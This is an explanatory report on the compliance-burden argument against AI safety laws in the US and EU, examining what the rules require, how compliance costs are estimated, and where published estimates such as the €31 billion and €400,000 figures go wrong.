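# Compliance-burden arguments against AI safety rules: claims, cost data and lobbying

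## What is the compliance-burden argument, and which AI rules is it aimed at?

The compliance-burden argument is that a rule burdens the firms it covers more than its benefits justify, so lawmakers should drop, delay or narrow it. The burden consists of the money and staff time firms spend to comply, and the delays and risks the rule creates for them. AI developers, investors and trade groups have used the argument against several laws on advanced AI in the United States and the European Union.

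One example is the campaign against New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. The act requires developers of the most powerful AI models to write and publish safety plans. The American Innovators Network urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the bill in *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, a campaign page warning that the bill would "crush small startups with compliance burdens". The group argued that compliance could require extensive documentation, reporting and external review, which smaller companies are least equipped to absorb. It also argued that the bill's threshold of $100 million in training costs would eventually catch every startup, because those costs add up over a company's life, and that the bill duplicated safety protocols many developers already followed. The page contains no estimate of what compliance would cost.

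### The argument in premises

Most burden arguments have the same parts as that page:

1. The rule costs the firms it covers a given amount.
2. The cost falls on particular people, usually small firms.
3. The rule buys little safety in return.
4. So lawmakers should drop, delay or narrow it.

Each of these claims needs its own kind of evidence. To check the size of the cost, an analyst needs staff hours, auditors' fees and weeks of delay, minus the business-as-usual share, the work firms would do without the rule. To check who pays, an analyst can often read the law's definitions and count the firms above its thresholds. The claim about safety is the hardest to check, since it depends on how far a duty changes what developers do and how much that change reduces the chance of a serious accident or attack. A rule could cost $10 million per firm but fall only on companies that spend billions,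 while a rule that costs $20,000 could keep a two-person company out of the market.

A reliable cost figure isn't enough to judge a rule, because the cost has to be compared with the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs covered firms a total of $50 million a year. If it guards against an incident that would do $1 billion in damage, it pays for itself by lowering the yearly chance of that incident by 5 percentage points. If the incident would do $100 billion in damage, a reduction of 0.05 percentage points is enough. People who agree about a rule's cost can therefore still disagree about the rule, because they expect it to prevent different amounts of damage.

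The remedy also has to match the complaint. If the problem is the cost to small firms, exempting them solves it and keeps the rule for everyone else. If firms cannot tell what a rule requires, clearer guidance would help, and so might a delay until that guidance exists. Dropping the rule altogether is justified only if it improves safety too little even when applied to firms that can easily afford it.

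The American Innovators Network's claim that many developers already follow internal safety protocols weakens its claim that the law would impose crushing costs. If they do, a law that duplicates those protocols costs them little extra. The claim of crushing costs then depends on newcomers that have no protocols yet, and on whether the law's text covers them.

### What the contested rules require

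The disputed rules have similar core requirements. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine approaches to governing frontier models (the most capable AI models) up to June 2026. It finds four recurring measures: developers write a safety framework, publish it, assess the model's dangers and take steps to reduce them. The approaches differ in whom they cover, who checks the developer's work and what happens when a developer doesn't comply.

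California's SB 1047 was the most far-reaching of the state bills. It aimed to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths from a weapon of mass destruction. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), developers would have had to use reasonable care in writing and following a safety protocol, though they could design its details themselves. The bill would also have required annual independent audits, starting in January 2026 according to the digest on LegiPlex. A late amendment, requested by the AI developer Anthropic, let the attorney general sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill anyway.

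Its successor, SB 53, and the amended RAISE Act rely mainly on disclosure. Gluck's section-by-section *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* notes that neither law explicitly requires any specific test. A large developer must describe how it handles catastrophic risk and then follow that description, and California's attorney general can sue if it does not. Much of the cost therefore depends on what the developer chose to promise, and a company with a vaguer framework has less to do.

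The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would add outside checking. As introduced, the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers, each carrying the duties of the tiers below it. Developers in the top tier would have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, to report on their safeguards at least every six months. The secretary of commerce could also suspend or restrict a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Neither state law goes that far. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on frontier developers in the areas it covers, which would address the complaint that state laws differ.

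Europe's AI Act of 2024 places duties on providers of general-purpose models, with heavier ones for models that carry "systemic risk". Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which is stricter than the American disclosure laws. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a company that signs the Code's safety chapter must define in advance the level of risk it will accept, and may go ahead with development and release only if the model stays within that level.

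The table gives the main terms. Computing thresholds are in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer.

| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalties | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Developers of models whose training took over 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million, or who spent over $10 million on further training of such a model | Safety protocol, yearly independent audit, ability to shut down models under the developer's control | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute; 30% for repeat violations | Passed August 2024; vetoed 29 September 2024 | Brookings; bill text for FLOP and penalties |
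| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers of such models; heavier duties where the law presumes systemic risk, above 10^25 FLOP | All: documentation and copyright policy, with relief for open-source models. Systemic risk: safety framework, evaluations, model report, incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 | artificialintelligenceact.eu; Act, Articles 51 and 101 |
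| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and professional users of AI in listed sensitive uses or regulated products; no computing threshold | Risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, conformity assessment | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; for small firms, whichever is lower | Original start date August 2026 for most systems; the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 | Act, Articles 8–49, 99 and 113 |
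| SB 53 (California) | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Published framework, report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 | Gluck |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operated in New York; academic research exempt | Framework and model reports as in SB 53, incident reports within 72 hours, ownership filing, share of the regulator's costs | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; $1,000 a day for a missing filing | Signed December 2025; applies from January 2027 | Gluck |
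| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Developers above 10^26 FLOP. Large: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months. Very large: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | All: model reports, incident reports within 72 hours. Large: framework, yearly audit, registration. Very large: continuing outside assessment | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per violation per day for defying an emergency order | Introduced 23 July 2026 | U.S. House of Representatives; Office of Rep. Lori Trahan |

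The FRONTIER Act is still only a bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no step after its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August a cosponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was pushing for a committee session on the bill in September and wanted to add language on containing models. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer and that none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

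The thresholds matter as much as the duties, because a claim about who pays can be true of one rule and false of another. The EU's compute threshold for systemic risk is one-tenth of the American one, and CSIS notes that the EU can also designate smaller models directly. The American rules also differ on which developers count as "large". A laboratory that has earned $100 million over three years, spent $2 billion on AI development and trained a model above 10^26 FLOP would count as large under the federal FRONTIER Act but not under California's SB 53. A retailer with $50 billion in yearly sales and a single frontier model that cost it $300 million would count as large under SB 53 but not under the FRONTIER Act.

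### Two regimes in one European law

The AI Act contains two regimes that bear on this debate. The general-purpose regime applies to developers of models such as those behind chatbots. The high-risk regime applies to AI systems in sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and in regulated products such as medical devices. Whether a system falls under the high-risk regime doesn't depend on computing power, so the regime can cover a five-person company selling software that ranks job applicants.

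Evidence about one regime is therefore of little use for judging the other, although people on both sides use it that way. What a maker of medical software pays to certify its product is not evidence about the cost of the Code of Practice's safety chapter, which concerns testing the most capable models for severe dangers. A defender of the Act would be making the reverse mistake by replying to the applicant-ranking company that only a few very large developers train models above 10^25 FLOP. That is true but irrelevant to the company, because its duties come from the high-risk rules.

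The regimes connect when a company builds a product on another company's general-purpose model, because it needs information about that model to meet its own obligations. Under the Code of Practice, the model's developer must normally supply the relevant documentation within 14 days of a request. This duty on the large firm reduces the small firm's work, so counting only the large firm's costs overstates the total burden.

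### Interested speakers and true claims

The American Innovators Network opposed New York's RAISE Act, and only some of its claims are true of the law that Hochul signed. Its complaint about documentation and reporting is accurate, because large developers must publish a framework, review it every year, report incidents within 72 hours, file details of their owners and pay a share of the regulator's costs. Its complaint about external review applied to the original bill, but CSIS reports that legislators removed mandatory third-party evaluation from the final text. Its claim that startups would carry "the same burdens as Big Tech" does not fit the signed law, which reserves most duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The group was criticizing an earlier version with a different threshold, so its objection may have been valid until the amendments addressed it.

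Commentators with no product to protect also make mistakes. Brookings correctly pointed out that opponents of SB 1047 had described it as covering small businesses and academics, though its cost thresholds excluded them. But Brookings also argued that the bill largely clarified an existing legal duty of reasonable care rather than creating new and potentially burdensome standards. The same article lists a yearly outside audit, a published protocol and a shutdown capability among the bill's requirements, and ordinary negligence law does not require a company to pay for an audit every year.

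Supporters of regulation also use the language of burden. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said its tiers would spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape", as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported. He accepted the claim about small firms and used it to narrow the rule. Industry critics had objected to an "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In the bill as introduced, continuing outside assessment applies only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. Critics of that duty would therefore have to show that the assessments cost too much, or catch too little, at companies of that size, rather than that they harm startups.

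## What does complying with an AI safety rule cost, and in what form?

Complying with an AI safety rule can impose three kinds of cost on a firm. Administrative costs come from writing and filing documents and keeping records. Legal uncertainty adds costs when an unclear rule leads the firm to pay for legal advice, do more than the law requires as a precaution, or withhold a product. Substantive costs come from changing how the firm develops or releases its products, such as by running more tests, strengthening security, or delaying or canceling a release.

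Governments use similar categories. The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025), a manual for officials who prepare EU laws, gives the example of a factory that pollutes the air. Keeping a register of its emissions is an administrative cost. If the factory must also meet an emissions limit, its new filters are an "adjustment cost", because they change how the factory works. The OECD's manual (2014) calls the cost of such filters a substantive compliance cost. (The OECD is an organization of mostly wealthy countries.) Neither manual has a heading for legal uncertainty. Both count the time firms spend working out a new rule as an "implementation cost", a type of substantive cost. The Commission puts unnecessary waiting and delay under "hassle costs", which most EU impact assessments leave out because the category is poorly defined.

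The Commission's categories also suggest that much of the work behind a safety document isn't administrative. Some EU laws require airports and certain industrial sites to draw up safety plans. The Commission counts only collecting information about the risks and filing the plan as administrative work, and excludes designing the evacuation strategy and running drills. It also excludes product tests required for certification. A frontier developer's safety framework resembles such a plan. Writing and publishing it takes staff hours, but the developer also has to decide which dangers to test for, run the tests and act on the results.

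### Administrative cost and the Standard Cost Model

Administrative cost is the easiest of the three to measure, because it consists mostly of staff time. Governments estimate it with the Standard Cost Model, which Dutch officials developed and other European governments adopted. It multiplies four numbers:

Administrative cost = hours per filing × hourly wage × filings per year × number of firms

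Northern Ireland's manual for the model, *Measuring Administrative Costs* (Department of Enterprise, Trade and Investment, 2014), gives a simple example. If 100,000 businesses must each do a three-hour task twice a year, and their staff cost £10 an hour, the total cost is £6 million a year.

To find what the rule adds, an analyst subtracts the business-as-usual share. The Commission's example is a company that must report all its greenhouse gases under EU law but would have to report its carbon dioxide under national law anyway. If carbon dioxide makes up 60% of the work, the EU rule adds only the other 40%. Subtracting the same 60% from the £6 million above would leave £2.4 million.

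AI developers already do some of what the new laws require. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a developer meets SB 53's duty to report on each new model if it already discloses the required information in system cards or model cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. Such a company would do nearly all of this work without the law. The duty therefore adds little new information, though it stops the company from dropping the practice later.

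Northern Ireland's manual measures the whole administrative cost, without subtracting the cost of work a business would do anyway, because that work is difficult to separate out in practice. Two official figures for the same rule can therefore differ widely without either being wrong.

The OECD warns that analysts are often more likely to be far off about how many firms a rule covers than about what each firm pays. The American Enterprise Institute's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* describes how California's economists estimated the cost of risk assessments under the state's privacy law. They assumed 120 hours per firm at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768. Their low scenario totaled $89 million, but the same cost per firm would total about $354 million if all 52,326 businesses under the privacy law had to comply. The hours came from conversations with people in the industry. The wage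 is a simple average of the rates for office staff, compliance officers and lawyers, which assumes that each group does a third of the work.

Rules on frontier models cover few firms, so the cost estimate depends more on the hours each firm spends. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters report to it every quarter. The department expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year across 15 companies, according to comments by CCIA (2024), a technology trade group. That is about 333 hours per company, or two months of one employee's time. At an assumed $150 an hour, each company would pay about $50,000 a year. CCIA called the quarterly schedule too heavy a burden and asked for one or two reports a year.

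The model's results are only rough. Northern Ireland's manual describes them as indicative because they rest on small, non-random samples. In a second example, the manual also miscalculates £6,140 multiplied by 100,000 businesses as £61.4 million instead of £614 million.

The model also covers only administrative work. The UK government's *Technical Annex* to a recent estimate of administrative burdens excludes changes in firms' behavior and any "cooling effect" on business, which understates the cost of a rule. The model leaves out benefits too, so repealing a rule always looks like a saving. Torriti argues in *Standard cost model* that the model could push the EU's regulatory reforms toward deregulation.

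Templates, fewer filings and the acceptance of documents that firms already produce all lower administrative cost. Software may lower it further. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) argues that developers will have to automate compliance whatever their budget, because AI systems are becoming too large and changeable for human experts to keep up with.

### Legal uncertainty

The cost of legal uncertainty is harder to measure, and usually only the firm has the data. The firm knows what it paid its lawyers, but it may not know how much of its caution the law required or what a product it withheld would have earned.

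*Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (Wu and Liu, 2023) gives one of the few detailed accounts. Wu and Liu are executives of PerceptIn, which makes self-driving vehicles. A European city invited the company to run a pilot program and asked for a plan covering 40 risk scenarios. PerceptIn had budgeted 20 staff-days and $10,000 for the process, but it took 400 staff-days and $200,000. Wu and Liu blame the lack of a standard procedure, since each answer from their engineers led to another round of questions.

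The case shows how uncertainty can multiply a budget, but it is a poor guide to the size of the cost elsewhere, because it is one company's experience as reported by its own managers, and it concerns vehicles on public roads before the EU's AI Act existed. Some of the 400 days also went into technical specifications and real-time data for the plan. A city could reasonably want these before allowing the vehicles on its streets, so that part is closer to substantive cost.

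Outsiders would struggle to check compliance cost figures. Wu and Liu point out that accounting standards let companies leave compliance costs out of their reports when the sums are not material, and that engineers' time on regulatory questions is recorded as research and development. Outsiders can see when a company launches a product in one country and not in another, but the reason may be commercial rather than regulatory.

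Working out what a law means takes roughly the same effort whatever a firm's size, so this part of the cost is a heavier burden for small firms. Large firms have lawyers on staff, but they can also lose more by misreading the law when fines rise with turnover, as they do under the AI Act.

Clear guidance and technical standards reduce uncertainty, and the lack of standards became an argument for delaying the EU's high-risk rules. More notice also helps, because firms tend to hire outside experts when large obligations arrive suddenly, according to the OECD. A law that lets developers design their own safety framework, as SB 53 does, allows them to choose cheaper methods, however, but leaves them less sure what will satisfy the regulator. The Commission says flexible rules can also cost the authorities more to enforce, because officials need more judgment to decide whether a firm has complied.

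### Substantive cost

Substantive cost includes the staff and computing time for extra tests, outside evaluators' fees, stronger security, and the income a developer loses when it releases a model later or not at all. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) note in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that complying with EU rules can also affect customers, by raising the price of an AI product or reducing what it can do. If customers react strongly to such changes, companies may prefer to leave the market.

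A developer can measure its testing costs from budgets and invoices. The cost of a delay is more speculative because it depends on when the model would otherwise have come out and how well it would have sold. The developer holds the evidence on both and has a stake in the answer. It can also count the same loss twice by adding the interest on its training bill to the profit it lost while the finished model was delayed. The OECD explains that the interest on money tied up in compliance and the profit that money could have earned elsewhere are two ways of measuring one cost.

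The cost of testing depends mainly on the model and the danger being tested for, so it varies less with a developer's size than sales do. The loss from a delay grows with sales, but a small company with only a few months of cash left may still find a delay harder to survive.

Lawmakers can lower substantive cost by weakening the duty, for example by requiring fewer tests. They can also design the duty to shorten delays, by letting developers test during training or release a model to a few customers while testing continues, and by setting a deadline for outside reviewers.

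When a duty is expensive, some firms will look for ways around it. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, describe steps that obey the letter of the AI Act while defeating its purpose. For instance, a company might place a person between an AI system and the final decision so it can argue that the system falls outside the Act's definition. Reorganizing a product this way costs money and may not make it any safer. The Standard Cost Model can't capture this, because it assumes every covered firm complies fully.

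### Fixed and proportional costs

A fixed cost is the same whatever a firm earns, while a proportional cost rises with revenue. If F is the fixed cost, R is revenue and v is the proportional cost as a share of revenue, then compliance takes up this share of revenue:

F / R + v

Fixed compliance costs take a smaller share of revenue as a firm grows. Wu and Liu illustrate this with a simulation in which two companies each face a fixed cost of $200,000 and a proportional cost of 5% of revenue. Compliance costs 15% of revenue for a startup with $2 million in revenue and 6% for a company with $20 million, which they call a tech giant. When they triple the fixed cost to $600,000, the startup's operating margin falls from 13% to -7%, while the larger company's falls from 22% to 20%.

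Assuming a fixed compliance cost of $600,000, a company at SB 53's threshold of $500 million in revenue would spend 0.12% of its revenue on compliance. The same fixed cost would be a larger share of a smaller company's revenue.

Data on American firms cast some doubt on the claim that regulation burdens the smallest firms most. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi and Zhang, 2022) estimates the share of each firm's wage bill spent on compliance work, based on the tasks that each occupation performs. The average was 1.34%. In the published version of the study, the share was highest in firms with around 500 employees, about 47% above that of the smallest firms. Exemptions for small firms may explain part of this. However, the study covers regulation in general, and wage data leave out companies that never opened because of the cost.

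An OECD working paper, *Regulatory compliance costs and productivity*, also bases its estimates on the tasks people do at work, and it puts the American share at 4.0% in 2012 and 4.2% in 2024. These figures are about three times the other estimate, probably because the two studies count different tasks as regulatory.

### A worked example

Suppose a large AI developer must publish a safety framework, report incidents, and hold each new model until its safety tests are finished. The first two duties resemble those in SB 53, which gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The hold is closer to the EU's Code of Practice.

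All the numbers below are invented. They cover one year in which the developer releases one model, and staff time costs $150 an hour.

| Component | Item | Calculation | Full cost | Business-as-usual share | Cost of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Safety framework | 1,200 hours × $150 | $180,000 | 50% | $90,000 |
| Administrative | Required incident reports | 6 reports × 40 hours × $150 | $36,000 | 0% | $36,000 |
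| Legal uncertainty | Outside lawyers | 300 hours × $1,000 | $300,000 | 0% | $300,000 |
| Legal uncertainty | Reports on borderline events, filed to be safe | 20 reports × 40 hours × $150 | $120,000 | 0% | $120,000 |
| Substantive | Safety tests | Staff, computing and outside testers | $1,500,000 | Two-thirds | $500,000 |
| Substantive | One month's delay | One month of the new model's extra profit | $100,000,000 | 0% | $100,000,000 |

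The administrative cost is $126,000, which is about what a government using the Standard Cost Model would report. Adding the lawyers, the borderline reports and the tests brings the total to about $1 million, and adding the delay brings it to about $101 million. The developer and the government could therefore publish figures 800 times apart without either making an arithmetic mistake.

The $100 million figure holds only if the month's profit is lost for good. If the model would have sold for eight months before a successor replaced it, and the successor also arrives a month late, the developer earns the same $800 million a month later. At 10% interest a year, the wait costs about $7 million. If the developer would have spent two weeks testing anyway, the rule causes only half of the delay. Even so, the delay costs more than everything else in the table combined.

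The developer's loss is also larger than society's. If its customers buy from a competitor during that month, part of the lost profit goes to the competitor. The Commission tells its officials to separate such transfers from net losses to society. If the rule holds back every developer for a month, fewer customers can switch, and each developer loses less.

The delay may also be the purpose of the rule. A duty to finish testing before release is meant to keep a dangerous model from reaching the public while tests are still running. If the tests find a serious danger, holding the model back is the benefit lawmakers wanted. If they find nothing, the delay was still needed to check. Leaving the delay out of an estimate understates the rule's cost, but an estimate that includes it should also count the harm the delay might prevent. For an incident that would do $100 billion in damage, the rule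 breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance by 0.001 percentage points at a cost of $1 million, or by about 0.1 percentage points at a cost of $101 million.

### Why cutting paperwork often leaves the main costs

Complaints about paperwork often include costs that are not administrative. In its campaign against New York's RAISE Act, the American Innovators Network listed documentation, reporting and external review together, although paying outsiders to examine a model's safety is mainly a substantive cost. PerceptIn's 400 staff-days may look like paperwork, but the company's complaint was that it couldn't tell when it had answered enough questions, a problem that a shorter form would not have solved.

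In the worked example, a template that halved the time spent on every document would save the developer $123,000. Legal fees and testing costs would stay the same, and the model would still come out a month late. If the developer's real objection is to the delay, simpler forms won't resolve it, and lawmakers have to decide whether the testing is worth the wait.

Cutting paperwork can also move costs elsewhere. The Commission gives the example of banks' reports on their large exposures, the big sums they could lose on a single client. These reports are a heavy burden for banks, but without them supervisors would have to investigate more. Similarly, if a government dropped incident reports for AI, officials might have to find out about dangerous failures in some other way, such as by inspecting developers, which would take staff time on both sides.

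## What do the existing cost estimates measure?

The best-known estimates of what AI rules cost are ex ante, meaning that analysts made them before the rules applied, by assuming how many hours or employees each duty would take. An ex post estimate would use what firms actually spent. The ex ante figures range from 0.07% of what a developer invests in a model to 17% of what an AI system costs to build. Much of the gap arises because the analysts estimated the cost of different rules and divided it by different totals.

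### The 2021 study for the European Commission

Many of the figures in the European debate go back to one report, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021). The European Commission paid for it to accompany its proposal for the AI Act, and a team from the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone wrote it. The Commission wanted the law to pass, so it had an interest in a low number, but the team published its tables and assumptions, so others can redo the calculations.

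The team estimated the cost of five duties that the Commission had outlined for high-risk AI systems before it drafted the Act, covering training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. The team based its calculation on an AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. It listed the tasks each duty involved and assigned each task a time from standard tables that Germany's statistical office uses for such estimates. The tasks came to about 343 hours a year, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. A fifth of an employee's working time added €12,800, security testing €5,000 and extra data €500. The total was €29,277 a year, or 17.2% of the development cost.

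The often-quoted 17% figure applies to a firm that does none of the required work already, and it compares a yearly cost with a one-time development cost. It excludes certification, which the same study estimated at another €16,800 to €23,000 per system.

Renda and colleagues then estimated the business-as-usual share, but they did not count what firms were already doing. They assumed that no industry was already doing more than half of the work, gave the IT industry the full half, and ranked the others below it on an index of how intensively they used data, so transport firms started at under 6%. They also assumed that the other industries would catch up over time. By 2025 the average saving was 36%, which brings the yearly cost down to €18,629 per system, or 11% of its value.

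Some of the team's choices make its estimate too low. Most of the specialists at one of its workshops thought €32 an hour was too little for AI experts. Doubling the pay of everyone in the calculation would raise the cost to about €53,000 a year, or 31% of the system's value. The team also left out outside lawyers and consultants, although many companies told it they would need legal advice for every duty, at rates of €250 to €1,600 an hour. It didn't count the cost of waiting for a certificate before a product can be sold, though it recognized this as a major cost.

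A separate calculation covers the quality management system that the Act requires from providers of high-risk systems. This is the set of procedures and records a company uses to control how it designs, tests and monitors its products. The figures came mainly from Koen Cobbaert, a health-software specialist at Philips, who described a medical-device company with 100 employees and one product. If the company has no such system, setting one up and getting the product through its assessment costs €193,000 to €330,050. Maintaining the system costs €71,400 a year, of which €9,000 is for an audit and €62,400 is for a full-time employee. A company that only has to upgrade an existing system pays €117,750 to €174,800 at the start. Six of the eleven people who answered a survey at the workshop thought Cobbaert's figures were the most realistic.

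To adapt these figures to smaller companies, the team treated part of each cost as fixed and scaled the rest with the number of employees. For a company of 50 people without a quality system, it estimated a first-year cost of €216,000 to €319,000, which already includes the year's running costs. The estimate also includes the full €62,400 salary, although that item grows with headcount in the team's own table. Scaling the salary as in the table would give about €185,000 to €287,000.

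### How €29,277 became €31 billion

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation used the same study to reach a much larger estimate. The Center is part of ITIF, a US think tank that Tech Monitor described as pro-industry. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, its analyst Benjamin Mueller also forecast that the Act would cut AI investment in Europe by almost 20%. The €31 billion follows from Renda and colleagues' tables in three steps. The last two rows below show the steps the team took next.

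| Step | Calculation | Result for 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI investment in the EU, higher of two forecasts | €15.5bn + €22.2bn + €32.0bn + €46.0bn + €66.3bn | €182 billion |
| Number of AI systems | Divide by €170,000 | 1.07 million |
| Cost if every system is high-risk and no firm already does any of the work | Multiply by €29,277 | €31.3 billion |
| Subtract the business-as-usual share | About 9% in 2021, rising to 36% in 2025 | €24.2 billion |
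| Keep only high-risk systems | Assume they are 10% of the total | €2.4 billion |

The Center's calculation stopped at the third row. Adding certification to the last row gives about €4.4 billion. Using the lower investment forecast gives about €1 billion before certification.

In September 2021, CEPS responded to the Center in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act*. CEPS correctly objected that the main duties apply only to high-risk systems and that the full 17% applies only to firms that don't already meet any of the requirements. However, the study's wording made the Center's mistake easy to make. Renda and colleagues wrote in their conclusion that compliance would cost roughly 17% of total AI investment, and they mentioned the 10% limit only in the next sentence.

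Mueller defended his figure to Tech Monitor, calling the 10% arbitrary and arguing that the sectors on the Act's high-risk list make up as much as 35% of the European economy. He also expected the share to grow, because he thought the Act's definitions were vague and regulators could extend the list. He was right that the 10% is an assumption. The study's team wrote that the real share was unknown, and the Commission expected it to be between 5% and 15%.

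But Mueller's 35% measures the size of whole sectors, and the Act regulates particular uses within them. CEPS pointed out that an AI system used in education is high-risk only if it assesses students or helps decide who gets a place. Even if 35% of all AI systems were high-risk, the total cost would be about €11 billion, or €8.5 billion after subtracting the business-as-usual share. Mueller's reply therefore supports at most about a third of his estimate.

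The two sides also argued about the business-as-usual share. A Commission spokesperson told Tech Monitor that normal companies have to make their products accurate and robust anyway if they want to sell them. Mueller replied that if this were true, nobody would need the law. The spokesperson answered that safety and fundamental rights could not depend on companies' good will. Mueller had a point, because where firms already do the work, a rule adds little safety as well as little cost. Analysts who subtract the business-as-usual share from the costs should also subtract it from the benefits. The €31 billion estimate is still flawed, however, because it assumes that no firm already does any of the work.

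The €31 billion forecast covers five years that are now over. The Act became law in 2024, and its high-risk duties were not due to start until August 2026. No firm was under any of the duties priced in the forecast during those years, although some will have spent money preparing.

#### The €400,000 small firm

Mueller also calculated that a small business with a turnover of €10 million would pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, or about 40% of its profits. CEPS suspected that the Center had added €330,000 and €71,400, and objected that its study had given different numbers. The addition is legitimate for a company's first year, and Renda and colleagues give the same sum themselves, as €401,450, for a company with 100 employees and no quality system.

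The Center wrongly applied that figure to a smaller firm. The small business in its example has up to 50 employees, but the study's highest figure for a company of 50 was €319,000. The press release also called the company typical, although the figure is the top of a range for firms starting from nothing. After the first year, the cost would fall to €71,400, or about 7% of the same profits.

The Commission went too far in the other direction. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said their impact assessment left out the cost of a quality system because most companies making AI systems already had one. The study gives reasons to doubt this for small firms. They seemed less likely to have a quality system, and many software companies were having to certify one for the first time under the EU's medical-device rules. Mueller argued that if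 established firms did have such systems, the requirement would favor them over newcomers. That is a fair point about which firms bear the cost, whether the right figure is €400,000 or €319,000.

In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson attributed part of the confusion to the Center treating the Commission's impact assessment and the CEPS study as one source. The Commission took most of its financial figures from the study but interpreted some of them differently and excluded some kinds of cost, so the two give different numbers. Haataja and Bryson called the Center a lobbyist, but they also criticized the Commission's analysis and asked the Commission to explain several points further.

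ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) excludes lost investment in startups, slower adoption of AI and the departure of entrepreneurs, because the Center could not quantify them. A Commission spokesperson complained to Tech Monitor that the Center had also ignored benefits such as legal certainty and public trust, but gave no figure for them. Mueller answered, also without a figure, that there was no evidence that a lack of trust was holding European AI companies back.

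The Center's numbers stayed in use after the dispute. ISACA's *The Potential Impact of the European Commission’s Proposed AI Act on SMEs*, an article for IT auditors and security professionals, used the €400,000 figure to predict that an example company with a 10% profit margin would make a loss if it adopted AI.

### The Future Society's estimate for general-purpose models

All of these figures concern the high-risk regime, so they don't measure what the rules for the most capable models cost. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, estimated that separately in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, published in December 2023 as negotiators were settling the final text of the Act. The group wanted stricter binding duties for models trained with 10^24 FLOP or more, and it cited its low cost estimate as a reason to adopt them. It estimated the cost of complying with Article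 28b, a European Parliament draft that it considered the most demanding version then under negotiation.

| Item | Model trained with 10^24 FLOP | Model trained with 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Extra internal evaluations | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Technical documentation and quality management system | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total compliance cost | €823,662 | €1,414,243 |
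| Investment in the model | €60.7 million | €1,992.5 million |
| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The Future Society assumed that a developer would need five more people for three months to carry out internal evaluations. Three would be operations or legal staff on €200,000 a year, and two would be researchers on €424,906, the highest salary the group found in a job advertisement. It assumed that each tenfold increase in computing power would lengthen the work by a third.

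The group put the cost of an external evaluation of the smaller model at about €92,000. This covers ten days of an expert's time at $3,000 a day, a fixed fee of €30,000, and a month of work by one and a half of the developer's employees. The group assumed that one model in ten would fail and need a second evaluation, which raises the expected cost to €101,162. For the larger model, it assumed a three-month evaluation and a 90% chance that the model would fail its first evaluation.

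Each share is the compliance cost divided by the sum of the investment and the compliance cost. For the smaller model, that is €823,662 divided by €61.5 million, or 1.34%.

The amounts are more precise than the inputs justify. Academics and nonprofits did most external evaluations at the time, often without charging a market price, so the group used fees from industries such as cars and medical devices. Its figure for the quality management system, about €330,000, matches the top of Cobbaert's range, so part of an estimate for frontier developers is based on a medical-device company with 100 employees. The group also added €30,000 for technical documentation, which Cobbaert's figure already included.

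The investment figures matter even more because the percentage depends on them. The Future Society counted the full price of the chips and other hardware used to train each model, as if the developer could never use them again. If only a tenth of that price were counted for the larger model, compliance would take about 0.6% of the investment instead of 0.07%.

At 10^24 FLOP the largest item is staff, which the group put at €41 million, half of what OpenAI spent on employees in 2022. A smaller company that trained such a model for €10 million in total would face a compliance cost of about 8%, so the group's word "negligible" would be wrong for a developer of that size.

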